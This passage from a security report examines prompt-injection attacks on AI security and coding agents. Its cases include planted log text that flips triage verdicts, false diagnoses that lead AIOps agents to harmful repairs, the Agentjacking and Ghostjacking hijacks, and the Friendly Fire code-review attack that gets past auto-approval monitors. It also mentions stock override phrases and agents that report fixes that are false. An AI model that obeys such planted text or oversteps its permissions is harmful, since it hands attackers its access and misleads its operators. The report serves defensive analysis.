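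Nakajima, who works in incident response at the Japanese company NTT DATA, reported a much more encouraging result in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. Nakajima tested an AI agent that looks for evidence on computers after a suspected break-in. In the test, the attacker already controls a Windows computer and creates a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at set times. The task's settings contain brackets that imitate the end of the agent's data, followed by an order, falsely attributed to an administrator, to report that there is no threat.

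Nakajima gave four models the job in four wordings and ran each combination 50 times. The strictest wording listed the steps and required an answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with fields for the verdict, confidence and reasons. The most casual was a request for a quick impression in one sentence. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Wording of the request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
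|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

How an analyst words a question can matter as much as which model they use. This is a problem for SOCs whose analysts paste logs into a chatbot with a hurried question.

The strict request probably worked better than Pandey and Bhujang's constrained output because it also required the model to look for specific warning signs and give reasons, so the model had to examine the tasks. The attack was also poorly suited to the strict request, since Nakajima's planted text was meant to make the model output a fixed sentence, which had no obvious place in the JSON answer.

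An attacker who guesses the output format can avoid that problem. Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool* (2026) reports an informal test in which every model had to answer in JSON. One piece of planted text included a complete answer in the right format, and a model specialised in security copied it word for word. All eight pieces of planted text fooled that model. Nakajima's zeros are still good evidence that asking precise questions helps, but JSON probably provides less protection than they suggest against an attacker who has studied the tool.

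### Does the text reach the model?

Text planted in logs can change what an AI tool concludes, but it does not always work. The Emerging Evaluations Project tested a log summariser that searches the logs and shows the model only the entries most relevant to the analyst's question, so the model may not see the planted text. The text was planted in a browser identifier and was meant to make the summary give the attacker's email address as the contact for reporting the incident. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs across five small open models.

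The attack succeeded 60.4% of the time with one planted entry among 10 log entries, but never with one among 50 or 100. With 50 entries, the planted one reached the model every time, but the model never followed it, perhaps because the surrounding entries diluted its effect. With 100 entries, the search never picked the planted one, so it never reached the model.

However, a SOC cannot rely on the volume of its logs for protection. An analyst investigating a suspicious address may ask the tool about only the ten entries that contain it. Smaller organisations also have fewer logs.

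Limits on field length may also hinder an attacker, but systems don't always enforce the documented limits. LevelBlue's tester consulted documentation that gave a 20-character limit for Windows usernames. The tester then entered 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field, and Windows logged them all. Microsoft decided that the issue did not need immediate servicing. If a limit is enforced, an attacker can split the text across several log entries for the model to combine. This method also evades filters that check one entry at a time, and it succeeded 76.4% of the time in tests by Karanjai and colleagues.

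Most of these experiments used invented or hand-picked logs, but Seymour's work at Salesforce follows planted text through a real company's SIEM to the agents that read from it. He lists four possible results: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analysis that cannot reach a conclusion, and tool calls chosen by the attacker. According to his published abstract, he also examined which of these are realistic and which are only theoretical, but the abstract includes neither his findings on this nor any success rates. The abstract is evidence that some fields carry planted text through a working pipeline, but not of how often the text then changes a verdict.

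### Do stronger models resist better?

Stronger models from the same developer usually resist planted text better. In Nakajima's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted it much better than the cheaper Flash-Lite whenever the request was loosely worded. Size is a poor guide to resistance when comparing models from different developers. Qwen3-235B, the larger of the two open models with their size in their name, followed the planted text almost every time unless the request was strict.

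Tests on other kinds of agent also show large differences between models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs read by agents that fix software faults. The share of commands the agents carried out ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. This suggests that training against such attacks matters more than general ability.

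Even the lowest attack success rate in the competition was about one in 200 attempts, and an attacker can send a website thousands of requests. But participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to cause. Most outsiders attacking a SOC would have much less information.

The Wolf Solutions article's results do not really support its title, which makes the opposite claim, that smarter models are easier to fool. The test covered small models that run on local hardware and used only eight pieces of planted text. Qwen 3.5 9B, a recent model, recognised the most attacks, flagging four of the eight as threats. The more useful finding is that planted text claiming false authority fooled nearly every model, including Qwen 3.5, which accepted a forged message from the security team as legitimate.

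### Cover stories instead of commands

The most recent test used Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. The model received each alert with up to 25 related events and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted. It could close any alert it judged harmless with enough confidence.

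Canale first added stock phrases such as direct commands and a fake tool call. These caused Flash-Lite to close one case wrongly but had no effect on Gemini 4. He then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker would control, received only the verdict, and tried again if the attack failed.

This worked much better. Flash-Lite closed 22% of the cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% at the first attempt, and three more attempts closed no others. These percentages exclude cases that the models had closed without planted text. Gemini 4's 17% is only 4 of 24 cases, but it suggests that a current model still has the weakness in a milder form.

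The first-attempt rates are probably the better guide to an attack by an outsider, who usually cannot see the verdict. The 56% figure is more relevant to a product that attackers can buy and practise on.

The successful text gave the model a cover story rather than instructions. It claimed that a technical team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair, made a command look like a routine health check, or cited a ticket number as justification. Training a model to ignore instructions in the logs does not solve this problem, because the model is accepting a false statement as true, as a human analyst might. Honest employees write similar explanations in the same fields, so somebody has to look tickets up in a system that the attacker cannot write to in order to confirm they are real.

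The models in Canale's study also made many mistakes when no text had been planted. Flash-Lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of a real attack, and Gemini 4 closed 21. A SOC that tests its tool only with planted text would miss this larger source of error.

An intrusion can set off several alerts, so wrongly closing one does not always mean missing the attack. Canale also tested a fuller system in which fixed rules limited which alerts Gemini 4 could close. The automated attacker tried to get Gemini 4 to close an alert from each of seven attacks and succeeded with two. Both had also triggered another alert that the attacker could not influence, so an analyst would still have seen them. Seven attacks are too few to establish a reliable rate.

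### Would an analyst notice?

Some manipulated answers contradict themselves. In the Wolf Solutions test, a model with 32 billion parameters correctly named an exploit and described how it would steal a password file. It then rated the event as merely informational, with 95% confidence, because the planted text contained an instruction to use that rating. An analyst who read the explanation would spot the mistake, and so would a simple program that compared the description with the rating.

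In *The Weight of Evidence*, a Microsoft poster at DEF CON 34, Wilson tests a purpose-built triage agent by changing exactly one piece of evidence in each trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning remained coherent, so a supervisor who checks only whether the explanation makes sense would approve the changed verdict. Wilson therefore recommends that SOCs first measure silent closures, where the agent dismisses an alert and nobody looks again, because unnecessary escalations at least reach a person who can correct them.

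## What can an attacker gain when the AI tool can also act?

An attacker who misleads an AI tool that can act gets to use the tool's permissions. In tests, outsiders without a password got agents to redirect a company's web traffic, run malicious code and hand over cloud credentials. The most effective planted text gave the agent a false explanation for a problem and a harmful way to fix it, and did not look like an order.

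### Borrowed permissions

The stranger in the earlier example probed the retailer's website, but the firewall blocked the request, and the stranger has no account on any of the retailer's systems. If the AI tool only writes summaries, the stranger can mislead an analyst but cannot change anything. If the retailer also lets the tool change firewall rules, install updates and edit the settings of the retailer's web domain, so that it can respond at night when no analyst is on duty, anyone who can influence the tool's conclusions can influence those systems too.

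Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using that authority.

The possible damage depends on the tool's permissions. If the tool can block addresses, an attacker might get it to block the retailer's payment company, much as outsiders could make the login-protection programs of 2007 block any address they chose. If it can install software, it might install the attacker's program. Control of the domain settings is especially valuable because those settings determine where customers' browsers and other companies' mail servers send their traffic.

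Conventional defences can easily miss this kind of attack because they mostly look for malicious programs and unauthorised access, whereas the agent uses valid credentials and tools that its owner gave it. The agent may even run under an employee's account, so that its changes are recorded under the employee's name. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, one of the security practitioners who advise IANS's clients, warning of "attribution collapse", in which a regulated company cannot establish who was responsible for a change or gather the evidence to assess how serious it was.

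### How a false diagnosis leads to a harmful repair

In the most detailed experiment on this problem, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents for "AIOps", or AI for IT operations (*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, USENIX Security 2026). These agents typically start work when an alert arrives. They read logs, metrics and traces to find the cause, then recommend a repair or carry it out. A SOC agent that investigates and responds to alerts works in much the same way.

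The attacker in this experiment can use the target's public website but does not know which model or agent reads the telemetry, or which fields the system logs. An automated tool finds the parts of the site that accept input, then sends them requests likely to fail, such as one for a page that does not exist or one to follow an unregistered user.

A failed request may carry the attacker's text into the telemetry, because applications often log the input that caused an error so that developers can investigate. Against one test application, the tool sent 120 requests and got the text into 29 records.

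A burst of errors can also set off an alert that starts the agent, so the attacker can both supply the misleading evidence and trigger the investigation.

The planted text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that fits it. In one example, the text attributed the errors to an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker controlled. The agent examined several metrics and then opened the web server's logs, where the text appeared in place of a username. It adopted both the diagnosis and the repair.

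Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking means that an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The agent's job is to explain the errors and stop them, and the planted text gives it an easy way to do both without abandoning its task.

### What happened in 180 trials?

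The researchers used three sample applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for such agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They also used two agent frameworks, which organise how a model reasons and calls tools. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can learn from past failures. They ran each framework with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

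The attacker aimed for one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a version with known security flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the resulting 36 combinations five times on a freshly reset system, for 180 trials in total. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair.

On average, 90% of the attacks succeeded.

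| What varied | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| Application | Online shop | 92% |
| Application | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent framework | ReAct | 91% |
| Agent framework | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| Model | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| Harmful repair | Add a malicious software source | 88% |
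| Harmful repair | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

The hotel service was the hardest target because the attacker could insert text only into web addresses recorded in its traces. Web addresses cannot contain spaces and some other characters, so the system replaced these with codes that garbled the message. The attack still worked 82% of the time, which suggests that awkward formatting alone is a weak defence.

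GPT-4.1 resisted the attack better than the older GPT-4o, probably because it more often identified repair advice as out of place in a username. But the attack still succeeded in 82.2% of trials against GPT-4.1 with Flash, the hardest pairing to attack. In 15 further trials with that pairing, the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11.

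Another language model judged whether each agent's answer matched the attacker's goal. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no mistakes, so the scoring is probably sound. A more important limitation is that the attacker had caused the errors, so there was no genuine fault for the agents to find instead of the planted explanation. During a genuine outage, an agent might find the right cause first, although an attacker can often wait until nothing else is wrong.

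The 90% also includes recommendations that nobody carried out. Where an engineer must approve each repair, the attacker still needs that engineer to accept the recommendation.

### Why did ordinary injection phrases fail?

Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack with ten stock injection phrases from public sources. Some were commands to ignore previous instructions, and others were requests to play a character without ethical limits. The researchers attached a harmful repair to each phrase. To make the test easy for the attacker, they used the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, and turned off the external filters that might have blocked the phrases before they reached the model.

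None of the phrases worked. In 53.6% of the runs, the agent recognised that somebody was trying to compromise the application and suggested countermeasures. In another 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, usually related to the errors. The remaining runs ended because the agent reached its step limit.

This fits the log experiments, in which direct commands never got an attack labelled harmless but forged approvals often did. The models have probably learned to recognise well-known injection phrases. A plausible diagnosis contains no such phrase, and all three injection detectors the researchers tried missed most of these false diagnoses.

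A security team that tests an agent only with well-known phrases could therefore get misleading results, because the agent may pass every test and still accept a false diagnosis nine times in ten.

### True details in a false diagnosis

In the web server example, the agent repeated the planted text in its diagnosis and added the exact name and version of the server, which it had looked up itself. The attacker had not supplied these details, and they were not public.

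Pasquini and colleagues saw agents do this often and consider it especially worrying. An engineer who receives the recommendation will probably check the facts that are easiest to check. The server is running that version, the errors did occur, and an upgrade is a normal repair. These facts make the diagnosis look carefully investigated, but they don't show that the old version caused the errors.

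The agent's report also leaves out the best clue that its central claim came from an outsider. In the original log entry, advice on repairing a web server appears in a field meant for a username, which is plainly odd. The report repeats the advice in fluent technical prose, so a reviewer who reads only the report can't tell where the advice came from.

The researchers did not test whether real engineers approve such recommendations, so nobody knows how much the extra details matter in practice. The worry is still reasonable because reviewers have limited time. For the same reason, human approval is a much better safeguard if the reviewer sees the original record behind the diagnosis, with the outsider's words clearly marked.

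### Agentjacking

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, has demonstrated similar attacks on commercial products. It sells protection against hijacked agents, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but its demonstrations are specific enough to be useful.

The first set, published in June 2026, involved Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website sends its reports using a key in the page's public code. Sentry made the key public so that visitors' browsers can report errors, but this also lets anyone copy the key and submit a false report.

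Many developers connect Sentry to coding agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to outside tools and data. Tenet submitted an error report that included a command, presented to look like Sentry's advice for fixing the error. When a developer asked the agent to fix open errors, the agent ran the command with the developer's permissions. Tenet called the technique Agentjacking.

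According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests and worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A successful attacker could reach the developer's cloud keys and private code repositories, and from there perhaps the systems that build and release the company's software.

Telling the agents to distrust outside data did not stop them from running the code. Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, suggested to TechSpective (2026) that the agent treats the repair as the logical result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about external data. Tenet cannot observe the agent's reasoning directly, but the explanation is plausible and fits the way Pasquini's agents built on the false diagnosis.

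### Ghostjacking

Tenet presented its second set of attacks, called Ghostjacking, at DEF CON 34 in August 2026. In the most striking one, the attacker gets in through a successful defence. Cloudflare runs a firewall for its customers' websites and manages many customers' DNS settings, which direct visitors and email to the right servers.

The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block. The request's browser identifier contains text that resembles a security scanner's report of a problem with the domain. The firewall blocks the request and logs the identifier word for word. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review blocked requests. The agent mistakes the text for a genuine finding, changes the DNS settings to fix the supposed problem, and reports that it has resolved it. The attacker can now receive the company's web and email traffic.

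SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that this worked in nine of ten laboratory runs against Claude Code. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be as low as about 55%, which would still be alarming for an action as serious as redirecting a company's email.

These runs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. In Shah's LogJack experiment, the same model carried out none of the commands planted in cloud logs. The two tests used different agents and tasks, so they are not directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that a model's resistance to planted commands is a poor predictor of whether it will resist a convincing false finding.

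Tenet also attacked agents connected to Datadog, a service that monitors software. Datadog customers put a key in their web pages so that visitors' browsers can send it data, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys publicly exposed. An outsider can use one to submit a fake urgent alert. When an engineer in Tenet's test asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command and disclosed cloud credentials.

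In another demonstration, Sentry's agent, Seer, read a false error report and included the attacker's suggested fix in its analysis. A coding agent then retrieved the analysis, treated it as reliable because it came from Seer, and ran the malicious code.

Tenet used one AI session to write the planted text for another. Each refusal gave the attacking model more information about what wording the target would accept, and the attack eventually succeeded.

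### How many organisations are exposed?

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The claim appears to be based on product use, since the article says 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable to the attack only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall's logs and has permission to change its settings.

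Tenet's narrower count is more informative. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. The real number may be higher, because the count covers only organisations that Tenet could identify. The count also does not establish that the attack would work on any of them.

### Why reading and acting are dangerous together

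Tenet argues that its three targets share one weakness: the same AI reads outside data and can act on it. Brown similarly says in IANS that "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line" once an agent can read a security log and change live systems.

Reading hostile content and having permission to act are each much less dangerous alone. An agent that reads hostile logs but has no permissions can do harm by producing a false report, but somebody else still has to act on it. An agent that has broad permissions but reads only information from trusted staff gives an outsider no easy way to influence it. This kind of attack works only if text written by an outsider can lead the agent to take an action the outsider wants.

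That path can be hard to see when a company has one agent read logs and another change systems, because the two tasks seem separate. But if the second agent accepts the first one's conclusions without question, the attacker's words still reach the agent with the permissions, as they did when Seer passed the false repair to a coding agent. A hurried employee who carries out every recommendation can give the attacker the same path.

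Permissions can also be broader than they look. A coding agent may have no tool for changing cloud settings, but if it can run commands on a developer's computer, it can often use any credentials stored there.

The strongest objection to removing these permissions is that they are much of the reason for buying the tool. An agent that can isolate an infected computer within seconds may prevent more harm than planted text causes, especially at night or in a company with few analysts. The case for limiting permissions is therefore strongest for actions that are hard to undo and rarely urgent, such as redirecting a company's email, which few emergencies require an agent to do without asking.

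Better models will probably make these attacks less reliable, but whatever the success rate, restricting what the agent can do limits the damage when the model is fooled.

### Who is supposed to fix it?

Tenet reported the Agentjacking attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter for one piece of planted text, but an attacker can reword the text, so the filter offers little protection against anyone who knows about it.

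Tenet also reported its Ghostjacking findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. It says the companies fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge a design problem they cannot solve on their side. This is Tenet's summary, not a statement by the companies, and it does not specify what Cloudflare or Datadog changed.

Anthropic did fix a different flaw Tenet had found, which let a malicious document get Claude's desktop app to send data past its network restrictions. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed it without issuing a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. The fix does not address Claude Code's tendency to act on a false finding in a log.

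The monitoring companies have a reasonable defence, because a firewall log should record what the attacker sent and a public error-reporting service has to accept reports from strangers. These companies could still mark which fields an outsider wrote, but they cannot control what a customer's agent does after reading them.

Sternberg told TechSpective that Anthropic cannot secure every agent either, because it does not know enough about each customer's business. He compared the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before the industry agreed on which security tasks were the provider's and which were the customer's. Without such an agreement, only the customer knows both what its agent reads and what it can change.

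### Has this happened outside a laboratory?

There is no confirmed case of a criminal or a government using planted telemetry to make a defender's AI agent take a harmful action. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. PointGuard sells security for AI agents, so it would have little reason to play down a real attack.

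Agentjacking came closer to one. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on errors the company injected, with confirmed cases at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Researchers sent the false reports in what the company calls controlled testing, but the agents belonged to real organisations, so the results are good evidence that ordinary working setups can be vulnerable.

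Pasquini's experiment is further from practice, because every trial ran on an isolated test system with sample applications. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) described an early version of the work, and a reader objected that the researchers had not tested commercial platforms, which often process telemetry before an agent sees it. Tenet's Datadog and Sentry attacks partly address this objection, because the planted text survived in both commercial services. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI-driven SOCs but did not test one. Seymour's tests on a working company's SIEM are closer to that setting, but have no published success rates.

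The models' age is another reason for caution. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so the 90% average describes old models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more recent, but Anthropic has since released newer models. Current models may well resist these particular texts better. They are unlikely to be immune, because Canale's cover stories sometimes got Gemini 4 to close alerts wrongly, although closing an alert is less drastic than changing a domain's settings.

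The lack of confirmed attacks is somewhat more reassuring here than for false clean verdicts, because a wrongly closed alert can stay closed forever, while a company whose email stops arriving will soon investigate. Stolen cloud credentials are easier to overlook, though. Even when a company discovers the damage, its records may show only that an authorised account made a change, and investigators could blame an employee's mistake or a stolen password without checking what the agent had read.

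## Is it safe to let AI agents inspect untrusted code?

An AI agent that can run commands is not safe to use on untrusted code if its computer holds passwords, cloud keys or anything else an attacker would want. In July 2026 two researchers asked coding agents to check a software library for security problems, and the agents ran a hostile program hidden inside it. Running the agent on a disposable, isolated machine would remove most of this danger. The researchers also concluded that governments and operators of critical infrastructure should reconsider using such agents for defence at all, but that is much harder to establish.

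### The Friendly Fire test

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published the Friendly Fire test on 8 July 2026. They added a hostile program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, along with text that led an agent to treat running the program as part of a security check. When they asked an agent to test the library's security, it ran the program without asking the user.

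The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both were standard Linux installations without plugins or special settings files. Each ran in a mode where a second AI model approves the agent's commands in place of the user and refers only the risky ones to a person. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and OpenAI calls it auto-review. At the time, users had to switch these modes on (The Hacker News, 2026).

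Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 noticed that something about the program did not fit, then ran it anyway. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also found no prompt injections when the researchers asked them directly whether the library contained any. Earlier, the maintainer of a different library had planted a blunt order to delete code, and Claude Code stopped when it encountered the order. As in the log experiments, text that looked ordinary worked better than an open command.

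The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", so it is repeatable, but they give no success rate. They stopped once the program had run, without trying to escape from a sandbox, gain further permissions or move to other computers. The Hacker News reports that the setup had no sandbox. Even without these further steps, such a program can usually read the developer's keys and files.

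### Why code review is a hard case

A reviewer often has to run untrusted code to find its flaws, because some appear only when the reviewer builds the library, runs its tests or feeds it unusual input. An agent allowed only to read code would be much safer, but it would miss some of these flaws. A user who asks for "security testing" has also arguably given the agent permission to run code.

The project's own documents cause a second difficulty. Most projects have a file that explains how to install, use and test the software. The reviewer needs this file, but it is also under review, and an attacker who can change the code can usually change the file too.

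Planted text is harder to spot in a library than in a log, where repair advice in a username field looks out of place. Readers expect a library's documents to include advice on how to test it. Knowing where text came from also helps less, because everything in the library comes from outside, including the legitimate instructions.

Human reviewers face the same problem, and experienced ones run unknown code on a disposable machine. A developer who starts an agent on a work laptop skips that precaution, perhaps without realising that a review may involve running code.

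The risk grows when no developer is watching. Many companies update libraries automatically, and AI Now warns that a company that adds an agent to check each update could trigger the attack it is trying to catch. The Hades campaign showed that attackers tamper with public packages, so the test's starting point is realistic. The Hacker News reported in July that it knew of no attacker using this technique.

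### AI Now's case against deployment

AI Now starts from language models' inability to separate data from instructions reliably, which it believes no model update will fix. It then considers the other protections and finds a problem with each:

- A company can stop the agent from running commands, but this removes much of what makes the agent useful.
- It can put the agent in a sandbox, but sandboxes have flaws of their own. AI Now cites two published in 2026 in Claude Code's sandbox.
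- It can make a person approve every command, but people pay less attention as the requests pile up, and someone without security training may not recognise a dangerous one.

Some risk therefore remains whatever the company does. People usually justify accepting it by saying that attackers have AI, so defenders need it too. In July, AI Now considered the claims about AI's value to attackers unproven and concluded that the known risk outweighed an uncertain benefit, at least where a failure could endanger public safety.

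A US executive order of 2 June 2026 promotes AI tools for cyber defence, and Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that use their models to find and repair flaws in other people's software. The AI Now Institute's policy brief, which is aimed at these efforts, says governments and other organisations must reconsider deploying such agents until they can fully account for the risks. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems, or whose output feeds an unprotected automated process or informs "security and safety-critical decisions".

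That last condition would rule out nearly every AI triage tool, including those that can only write a summary for an analyst, which Friendly Fire did not test. The log experiments give reason to worry about false summaries, but a false summary usually does less harm than hostile code running on a server. An organisation has to weigh the risk of false summaries against the risk of leaving alerts unread.

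AI Now's claim about the models has better support. A single attack worked on four models from two companies, and David C also doubts that a complete fix is possible. The failure rate could still fall, however. A company might accept a hostile program running in one review in 10,000 but not in one in ten, and a test that doesn't report a success rate can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

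### Would isolation or human approval solve it?

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update cannot solve the problem but rejects AI Now's conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he, like Tenet, blames letting the same agent read untrusted data and act on sensitive systems. He adds that only a classifier guarded the agent in this case, and proposes separating the reading from the acting.

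An isolated machine limits the damage fairly well. If the machine holds no keys, cannot reach the company's network and is wiped after the review, a hostile program has little to steal and nowhere to send it. AI Now is right that sandboxes sometimes fail, but an attacker would then have to escape the sandbox as well as deceive the agent. Friendly Fire provides no evidence on how hard that is.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, makes a similar case for Codex, which by default asks before running commands, blocks network access and prevents programs from writing outside the project folder. He argues that these settings would interrupt most of the attack, but he relies on the product's documentation and did not rerun the test. He also accepts that a developer who sees dozens of requests may approve the wrong one.

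Isolation protects the computer, but it does not prevent the agent from reaching the wrong verdict. An agent could run a library's hostile code harmlessly in a sandbox and still report that the library is clean, and the company would then install it on its real systems. The agent's approval should therefore not be the only check a new library must pass before the company installs it.

Asking a person to approve each command is a weaker defence than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of permission requests, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. More directly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a test, while the approving model caught 89%.

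These figures support AI Now's doubts about human oversight. They also suggest that the self-approving mode AI Now criticized is safer than the human reviewer it replaces, at least for the kinds of command Anthropic tested. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but its earlier results were not especially flattering. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approving model missed 17% of 52 commands in which an agent had overstepped a real user's request.

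That earlier article also lists running code copied from outside projects among the actions the approving model should block, but the model did not block Friendly Fire. One possible reason is that the model trusts the project the user is working in, and a stranger's library on the user's disk can look like such a project. AI Now did not test this explanation.

Companies can also no longer assume that Claude Code will ask for approval before acting. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026, five weeks after Friendly Fire appeared. Its current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data. Administrators can switch it off. Anthropic warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety"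 and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

### Have the companies answered, and do newer models resist?

Neither company appears to have responded publicly to Friendly Fire. AI Now told both about the attack, which falls outside their programmes for reporting flaws. ITPro reports in *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* that neither had responded to its request for comment by publication.

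Both companies advise against relying on the approving model alone, although a user who accepts the default settings may never read that advice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI built its Auto-review feature to judge requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, which a user would otherwise have to approve. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "not a deterministic security guarantee" and says it should complement a good sandbox.

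Anthropic has also published results for newer models. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in auto-review, 5.83% succeeded, or about 42 of 720 attempts. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the OpenAI figure may already have been out of date.

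This is good evidence of progress on the attacks Trajectory Labs tested, but it is little evidence about code review. In some tasks the agents received text from tools, and in others they operated a web browser through screenshots. The attacks tried to cause harm such as leaking data, committing fraud or stealing passwords, which is a different test from hiding a hostile program in a library under review. Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in Trajectory Labs' test, but in Friendly Fire it ran the hostile program on a version of Claude Code that was only slightly older.

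Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports a similar, later result. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Opus 5 to run hostile code in up to 80% of attempts, though in very small samples. Rehberger used a different attack, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of Friendly Fire on models released since July. A company has to test its current agent to find out whether it would run the Friendly Fire program, and AI Now has released a harmless version for this purpose.

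### Do fast attackers make AI defenders necessary?

AI Now's doubt that AI helps attackers much is the part of its argument that has aged worst. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026), written with Google's incident response company Mandiant, described "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent frameworks. These frameworks were built for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

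ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an earlier case from Google's researchers in which attackers used agents to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks also reduce the skill an attacker needs. DiMolfetta's *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (2026) reports that by December, Amazon executives were saying that attackers with these tools can move quickly and blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

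Google, Cisco and Amazon all sell security products or services, but the cases involve real intrusions, and together they make it hard to deny that AI gives attackers a practical advantage. They are weaker evidence that defenders need AI agents. An automatic rule that locks an account or disconnects a computer also works at machine speed, and attackers cannot stop it with written instructions. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that the attackers' frameworks succeed through persistence and many attempts, without needing new kinds of exploit, and that defenders can slow them by limiting those attempts.

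Speed also matters more during an intrusion, when an hour's delay can determine how much the attacker steals, than during the review of a new library. That review can usually wait until someone sets up an isolated machine, and later reviews can use the same machine with almost no delay. Urgent security updates are a partial exception, because a slow review leaves a known hole open while attackers are automating their search for it. Even then, the company can review the update quickly without giving the agent its cloud keys.

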